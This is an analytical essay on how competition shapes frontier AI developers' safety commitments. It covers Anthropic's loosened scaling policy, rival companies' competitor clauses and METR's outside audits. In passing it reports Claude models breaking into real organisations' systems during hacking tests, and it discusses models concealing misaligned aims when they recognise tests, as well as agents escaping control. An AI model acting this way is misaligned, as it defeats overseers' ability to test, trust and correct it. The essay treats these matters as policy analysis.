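In the two-developer game, the developers at least lose their winnings if there is a disaster, but many real harms are externalities, which would fall mainly on other people. When someone uses a model to make sexual images of a real person without consent, for example, the victim suffers most of the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, points out that companies have less reason to prevent a harm if it is spread thinly, slow to appear or hard to trace.

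Lawsuits could make the developer bear some of that cost, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law can do this. The company that trained the model, the company that built an app on it and the person who used the app may all share responsibility, and outsiders rarely know enough about a developer's safety work to show where it went wrong. Governments face similar competitive pressure, since a country that requires more testing may worry about countries that don't.

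If none of the harm reached the developers, one that skipped the checks alone would expect 80, and two that both skipped would expect 50 each, the same as if both had checked. They would no longer share an interest in the checks, so trusting each other would give them no reason to check. Only outsiders would be harmed, so only they would have a reason to insist on the checks.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to if-then commitments. It argues that companies resist fixed triggers because these take away flexibility that managers may want when competition gets tougher. False alarms add to the resistance because each one makes the standard less credible and creates pressure to relax it.

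In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at about 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions. The drop suggests that they think the risk can be reduced. These estimates are opinions from people who may have chosen the field because they were worried about AI, and the survey counted even a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

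### Can competition make developers safer?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. But he argues that a "race to the top", in which rivals raise their safety standards because customers, staff or the public reward it, is a powerful way to counteract this. His main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

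In the two-developer game, this amounts to a bonus for checking, which would have to be worth more than 14 if the rival checks and more than 20 if the rival skips. Better recruits and loyal customers could conceivably be worth a fifth of the prize, particularly if the recruits also help the careful developer catch up.

The direct evidence for this is mostly Amodei's word. He has seen thousands of hiring decisions, so his experience is some evidence, but he also runs the company that the story makes look good. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. The spread of safety frameworks is consistent with his account, but pressure from governments at the Seoul summit could explain it equally well.

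*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It models a company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, presumably because a safer product takes customers from rivals. But the supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position when they sell other businesses access to their models.

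A race to the top should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see and rivals can copy cheaply, such as publishing a framework. It should work much less well for a long pause, which is expensive to copy, or for thorough testing, which job candidates can hardly judge. It also works only if people who care about safety are scarce enough to have bargaining power. If AI models take over more of the research, as Anthropic expects, developers may need fewer of these people.

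Amodei also acknowledges that a company in the lead does more to raise its rivals' standards, but that its lead speeds up the whole field. A developer that believes its good example depends on staying ahead has a respectable reason to skip any check that might make it fall behind. If it then drops a burdensome practice, its rivals can drop theirs too without losing recruits to it.

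## How developers have loosened promises because of their rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, mainly because its rivals might keep going while it paused. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for competitors in their safety frameworks, but on different terms.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

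The first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

The original 2023 promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company added a footnote with a second exception that was much easier to meet. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

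The policy did lead Anthropic to develop classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company built them to meet ASL-3, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons. It began applying ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and describes the cost as reasonable.

Anthropic loosened several requirements in 2024 and 2025, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In October 2024, it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided would trigger more tests instead of stricter safeguards. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model's weights.

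Anthropic did not attribute any of these changes to competition. It defended the May change by arguing that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards, than from theft by one of a few skilled employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the same month that it started applying the standard. Failing to meet the standard would have forced it to hold back a model, so it had a motive to make the standard easier. Whether rivals influenced the change is a guess.

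### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic said it was addressing a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

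The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help someone with a basic science degree make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
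| Help expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on it | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk | Make a strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
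| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log all critical development work, research better security, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither states, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself could cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own for known weapons and for sabotage. It doesn't predict this for new weapons, and it says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research. The company's commitments remain firmest where it already knows how to meet them, and it has turned the hardest requirements into recommendations.

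The announcement gave other reasons besides the collective action problem. Anthropic's models had become too capable for quick biology quizzes to be informative, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models arrive before the results are ready. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but the uncertainty weakened its case for others doing the same. It had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but found the US government more interested in competitiveness.

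Both of these complaints stem from competition. A company with no rivals could wait for a better test if the first was ambiguous, and Anthropic wanted governments to act largely because governments could bind other developers.

Anthropic also loosened its promise because it feared that a single company might find the safeguards for later levels technically impossible. It cited the research institute RAND, which says that SL5, its highest standard for protecting model weights, is "currently not possible". But it isn't clear that the old promise would ever have required SL5, because Anthropic had left its later levels largely undefined. Even for automated research, Anthropic now recommends security roughly at SL4, one level lower.

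### Goals and reports in place of a stop

Anthropic replaced the hard stop with two kinds of publication. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals the company sets for itself and grades in public. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026 to find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The company had moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 1, 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

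This work was useful and finished early. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. If it had failed, it would only have had to report the failure. Under the old policy, by contrast, a missing safeguard was a reason to stop building the next model. The company can also add harder subjects to the list. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic added a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

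The other publication is the risk report, which Anthropic must issue every three to six months. In it the company describes what its models can do, how it guards against misuse and misbehaviour, how much risk remains, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. Misaligned models are those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic has already found.

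A reader can learn far more from a risk report than from a statement that a model is below a threshold. But the argument in a report can weaken gradually, and no particular flaw in it obliges Anthropic to stop. When a developer fails an if-then condition, everyone can see that it should stop.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk is acceptable. If they rely heavily on a marginal risk argument, that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors. Anthropic must then also publish what it knows about its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, and admit if the absolute risk is high. On Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, the founders and employees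 can together overrule the trust, which makes it a weaker check than it sounds.

### When Anthropic still has to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains the remaining commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which in Version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

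Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection before going ahead.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but it doesn't promise to delay in the meantime.

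These rules don't cover the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Suppose Anthropic is level with two competitors, only one of which can prove that its models are safe. Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to wait, because it has no lead and one rival can't prove its models are safe. This would be true even if that rival had good safeguards but poor evidence for them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic may continue when it is unsure.

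### Changes since February

In April, after readers raised the question, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in cases Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of attitude, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Its actions since then have been consistent with that attitude. In November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had put the general release of new advanced models on hold.

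Other revisions tightened the policy. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Since July, the company has had to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report, at least in general terms. But in the same update, it stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted version, and now guarantees this for at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

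The definition of automated research changed most. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

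Anthropic has to compare the pace of progress with both the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect now without AI's help. If AI tools doubled a rate of progress that would otherwise have halved, the overall pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic made this explicit in July, explaining that the threshold is meant to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement. That aim is coherent, but it means AI could account for half of progress without meeting the threshold.

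METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had now met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, and it did not name the future models or say when they would arrive.

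Under a policy like the 2023 one, crossing such a threshold would have required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards ready or stop. Under the current policy, crossing it commits Anthropic to the logging, security research, testing and reporting in its own plan, and Appendix A also applies if the expected models are imminent. Neither duty to delay seems to apply, because OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lead, and it would be hard to collect strong evidence that every close competitor is safe. On December 2 Anthropic still listed Version 3.4 as the current policy.

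### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A competitor clause makes a developer's safety duties depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

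Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February 2025, has a vaguer clause. Google reasons that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It treats those safeguards as recommendations to the industry and says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

| Framework | What triggers the clause | Effect on safeguards | What the developer must disclose |
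|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | The overall risk, including from its own models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, but must stay more protective than the rival | The change, and information to show it is still more protective |
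| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field don't adopt similar protocols | Google may not adopt its own | Nothing specific to the clause |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rival is close, or every close rival is demonstrably safe | Anthropic must delay until its own are good enough | Its comparison with rivals, if it relies on marginal risk |

From October 2024, Anthropic had to stop unless a rival was behaving recklessly. Its rewritten policy lets it continue unless its rivals' weakness or good conduct obliges it to stop. Anthropic also wrote in Version 3.0 that it had previously committed to safeguards "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That is too strong, because the footnote had allowed it to take a reckless rival into account since 2024.

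OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited of those that let developers relax their commitments, but if several developers have such clauses, standards could still fall step by step. Suppose developers A and B each block 95% of attempts to misuse their models for weapons, and C releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. B invokes its clause and drops to 80%, still well above C. A now has two rivals with weaker safeguards and drops to 85%, still above both. If C, which no longer looks so bad by comparison, then falls to 50%, A and B may have grounds to weaken their safeguards again.

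OpenAI's rule against meaningfully increasing overall risk should prevent this, because letting more attacks through at A and B adds to the danger unless every attacker would have used C anyway. But OpenAI itself judges whether an increase is meaningful, and each in a series of small increases could seem negligible. Public notice helps most here because it lets outsiders add up the increases, but Google's clause doesn't require it.

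Clauses that depend on what rivals do can also leave developers waiting for one another. If two companies each promise to adopt a safeguard only if the other does, they keep their word whether both adopt it or neither does. Anthropic's promise to copy good safeguards pushes standards up, but only when those safeguards are affordable.

### Would stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic's case against a unilateral pause depends on whether pausing would increase the risk from rivals by more than it reduces the developer's own. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year, and its rivals' models together have a 6% chance. If the careful developer stops, it removes its own 2%, so the total risk rises only if stopping pushes the rivals' risk above about 8%, an increase of a third.

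The risk from rivals could rise if they win the careful developer's customers and revenue and use them to build faster. It could also rise if the careful developer can no longer study the most advanced models or persuade others to protect theirs. Both effects take time. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to increase that risk by a third, but a year-long pause plausibly could. The argument therefore supports a limit on how long a company will stop alone much better than it supports having no duty to stop.

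This argument also assumes that rivals would take a careful developer's place. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits that assumption, since Anthropic carried on, but theoretical work supports it less. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, though by less. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues analysed, the risk is usually lower with fewer teams, so if one developer dropped out, the others might be less inclined to take risks. Neither model includes the loss of the careful developer's safety research, which may be the most serious harm.

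Anthropic also assumes that being at the frontier gives it influence. Its best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that its approach helped to shape laws in California, New York and Europe. But when Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Anthropic sold, so Anthropic had this influence without being in the lead. Amodei accepts in a footnote that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

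Amodei also cites Anthropic's restraint as evidence. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports his defence that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. These decisions probably cost Anthropic money. They show that a leading developer can exercise some restraint, but they would show influence only if its competitors had followed.

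Amodei also opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The strength of this reason depends on how far behind the developers backed by those states are. If they were several months behind, the leading developers could delay for several weeks and still be ahead.

The reasoning is hardest to accept as a rule for everyone, because each leading developer can sincerely believe it is more careful than the others. Each would then conclude that it must not stop alone, which would put them all back in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic recognises this and says the best remedy is probably for outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

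### Broken promise or honest revision

A promise to pause is valuable because it binds a company when pausing would hurt its business. For more than two years, Anthropic's promise gave recruits a reason to join and governments a reason to listen, while the promise was easy to keep. Anthropic then withdrew it, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels". Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. To anyone who had relied on the promise, Anthropic appears to have withdrawn it shortly before it would have had to act on it.

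Anthropic replies that the alternative was worse. It says it could have written the undefined ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements to be easy to meet, which would have kept the promise in name while defeating its purpose. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare that models lack dangerous abilities suggests that this temptation was real. xAI kept its honesty rule in name when it announced that the rule didn't cover a model that would have failed it. Anthropic, by contrast, published its new policy with an explanation, so critics know what it gave up.

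Anthropic's openness is a good reason to prefer its conduct to a concealed breach, but it doesn't show that the company had to give up so much. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and the 2024 exception for a reckless rival, perhaps with a time limit. It would then have had to identify a particular competitor and justify going ahead. Now it can go ahead as long as it lacks proof that its competitors are safe.

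Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and reserved the right to revise it, so it broke no rule of its own. But a commitment that a company can rewrite before the condition arises is closer to a statement of intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, concedes that a developer can be the best available and still not be good enough. Anthropic has given up more than OpenAI or Google, though it has also explained itself more fully than they have had to.

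### Shorter tests and a resignation at OpenAI

A developer can also do less of what it promised without changing its framework. OpenAI may have done this when it cut its testing time, which the Financial Times reported in April 2025. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and this is one of the few cases in which insiders named rivals as the cause.

OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be accurate. An automated test can finish overnight, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how much a developer checked. But some dangers are found only when skilled people have time to explore a model, and automation does little to speed that up. The report also describes OpenAI more than a year before it halted much of its research to improve security.

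More recently, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson was better placed than an outsider to know whether the company's published assurances matched its practice, so the criticism deserves more weight. But competition may not be the cause, since poor management or growth can also lead a company to neglect safety.

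## What outside audits add, and when they can be trusted

OpenAI and its former safety writer, David Robinson, disagree about whether the company takes enough care, and nobody outside it can see the records that would settle the matter. A developer knows far more about its models than customers, rivals or governments do, so outsiders may be unable to tell an honest assurance from marketing. An audit narrows this gap if an independent party sees the evidence and reports on it candidly.

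### What outsiders can't tell for themselves

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a published version can differ from a private one. The published version said that AI had sped up the company's research substantially, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way for Anthropic to meet its own threshold for automated research. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers thinking that the company was further from that threshold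 than it privately believed.

Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months.

Preparing for an outside review sometimes leads a developer to find a problem it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481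 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It published the correction itself, and it might eventually have found the missing batch without the review.

Outsiders may also interpret an incident differently from the company that caused it. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including that the company told Congress the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic later walked the statement back.

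### Why a careful developer might want an audit

Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones tend to drive the good ones out. Suppose that customers would pay 120 for a model from a careful developer and 80 for one from a careless developer, and that being careful costs 15. If half of all developers are careful but customers don't know which half, they will pay either kind 100. A careful developer then keeps 85, while a careless one keeps 100.

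| Auditor | Careful developer keeps | Careless developer keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 100 |
| Catches every careless developer | 105 | 80 |
| Catches half of them | 92 | 93 |

In this example, an auditor who catches every careless developer makes care profitable. If the auditor catches only half of them, every developer still has a slight reason to be careless, because customers know that some of the developers who passed are careless and will pay only about 107 for a model that passed.

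The example covers only the harms that customers care about. A business might pay more for a coding tool that won't delete its files, but probably not for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Governments, staff and rivals have more reason to ask about the weapon risk. Recruits could reward a company for a good audit, as Amodei hopes they do for other responsible practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised, which misleads the rivals they turned down. A published audit would at least give applicants something specific to cite.

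An audit gives B a way to find out that A has skipped its checks, which B lacked in the repeated version of the two-developer game. In that game, A gains 14 by skipping once and loses 10 in every later round if B finds out and stops checking too. If A expects four more rounds, it does better to keep checking as long as the audit has more than a 35% chance of exposing a skip. With two more rounds, that chance has to be above 70%. An imperfect audit can therefore sustain cooperation, but it has to be more likely to catch skipping when developers think the race is nearly over. False alarms also do harm, because B would stop checking even though A had not skipped.

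Developers also have trouble learning from each other directly. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult, so their researchers mostly rely on one another's public reports. These reports seldom contain enough detail for a rival to copy a safeguard and test it. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can.

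### How an audit works

An auditor and a developer first agree on the scope. The auditor might check whether the company tested the model it is about to release, whether it followed its safety framework, or whether its argument that the risk is low holds up. Cotra thinks much talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, outsiders should spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists would. A narrow audit is still useful where a company has promised something definite, such as a log of all critical development work.

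The auditor then needs access, and what it can find depends heavily on how much it gets.

| Access to | What the auditor can learn | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | How well the safeguards work against ordinary users | Abilities that the safeguards conceal, and anything unreleased |
| Internal models | What the models can do without safeguards | Whether the company acts on the results |
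| Documents | The company's evidence and reasoning | Whatever the company left out or didn't notice |
| Staff | Doubts, shortcuts and near misses | What staff don't know or won't say |
| The training process and its records | Whether training taught the model to do well on the tests, and how it behaves in real work | Problems buried in more records than anyone can read |

An audit's strength depends on more than access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors see more of the organisation, stay longer and take less on trust. At level 1, they examine particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, they verify the developer's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level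 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The scale is useful because "audited" could mean two weeks with a released model or a year inside the company. A developer could get a clean result at level 1 by withholding unfavorable evidence. An auditor at level 4 would have to rule that out, which is much harder.

Outside testers face the same problem as the developer's own testers, which is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists, among the limitations of its argument, the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Auditors can partly get round this problem if they see records of the model's real work and compare them with its behaviour in tests. The hacking incidents show the reverse problem. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in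 a simulation with no internet access, when it was actually attacking real systems. Good behaviour in ordinary work doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well when it mistakes real systems for a simulation.

The developer usually comments on a draft of the auditor's report and may ask for redactions. A developer with a veto can suppress a bad report, and even one that can only redact may remove the evidence that makes the report convincing. For its November reviews, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know when the published evidence is incomplete.

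A bad audit result doesn't oblige the developer to act unless it agreed to in advance. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's threshold for automated research on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold, a judgement METR may have influenced. Even then, nothing in Anthropic's policy seems to have required a delay.

### METR's October review

METR examined Anthropic's case about misaligned models in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes, mostly to wording, in response to Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions. This review would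 probably rank near the bottom of the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, because the reviewers saw only what Anthropic had written.

Much of Anthropic's argument rests on the claim that its models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in everything they do without the company knowing. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' behaviour each suggest that this is unlikely. Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its examination of how it trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together these four reasons could justify "very unlikely", but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that hides its aims whenever it recognises a test could undermine more than one of them. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.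 Anthropic included a review of the whole assessment by Claude, but this can hardly count as an independent opinion.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

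A rough calculation shows that these judgements are consistent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 2% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.2%, which is low even though the odds on alignment and safeguards are poor. If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable enough and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises to 4%. A developer that argues its models are safe because their capabilities are limited will need a different argument as the models improve, and METR didn't think that Anthropic had one ready.

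The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its published risk report, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's report alone would not have shown readers that the omitted evidence was unfavorable, though they still don't know what the examples were.

METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research. Anthropic gave the reviewers the report's redacted passages, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that the sample was too small and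 that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the claim, as did the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

People could easily have taken reassurance from either review without learning much from it. Someone who reads only "METR agrees that the risk is low" will miss the most useful finding, that Anthropic hadn't shown this. Mowshowitz included both findings in his heading for the October review, but companies and journalists won't always do so. Auditors could make this omission less likely by grading the developer's evidence separately from the level of risk.

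### What the redactions take away

Anthropic gave METR much more access for the next assessment, letting METR's researchers study internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

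The public got less of the supporting evidence, though. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Outside scientists, who might have interpreted it differently, can't examine it.

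Cotra's case for publishing evidence applies to outside audits, because outsiders who can see how an evaluator reached its verdict can judge the evaluator too. That makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Outside scientists also stand to lose from a catastrophe without gaining much from faster progress. Anthropic replies that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern for anyone worried about a race, since an audit that helped rivals speed up would be a poor safety measure.

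The headline may also affect the race, because rivals now know how fast Anthropic is moving, even if they don't know how. Theoretical models differ on whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh's model, which fits today's developers better, suggests that it could support restraint. Governments also need to know the speed to decide whether to act. Publishing the speed probably does more good than harm, but this is less clear than it is for facts about safeguards.

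Audit reports don't always need heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. METR states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The subject may explain the difference, since a developer's research methods are more valuable to its rivals than most facts about its monitoring. Where secrecy is unavoidable, a second evaluator could help by reading the redacted evidence and saying publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

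### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company can notice things that nobody thought to show a visiting reviewer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei considers this the key step towards making any agreement to slow down verifiable.

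Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. These examiners can demand records, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions but can't compel Anthropic to do anything. Being inside a company helps an evaluator see problems, but someone still has to make the company fix them, and even supervisors with legal powers can fail to do so. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

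Anthropic has moved quickly on access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings but has given up the veto it held over the October review. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

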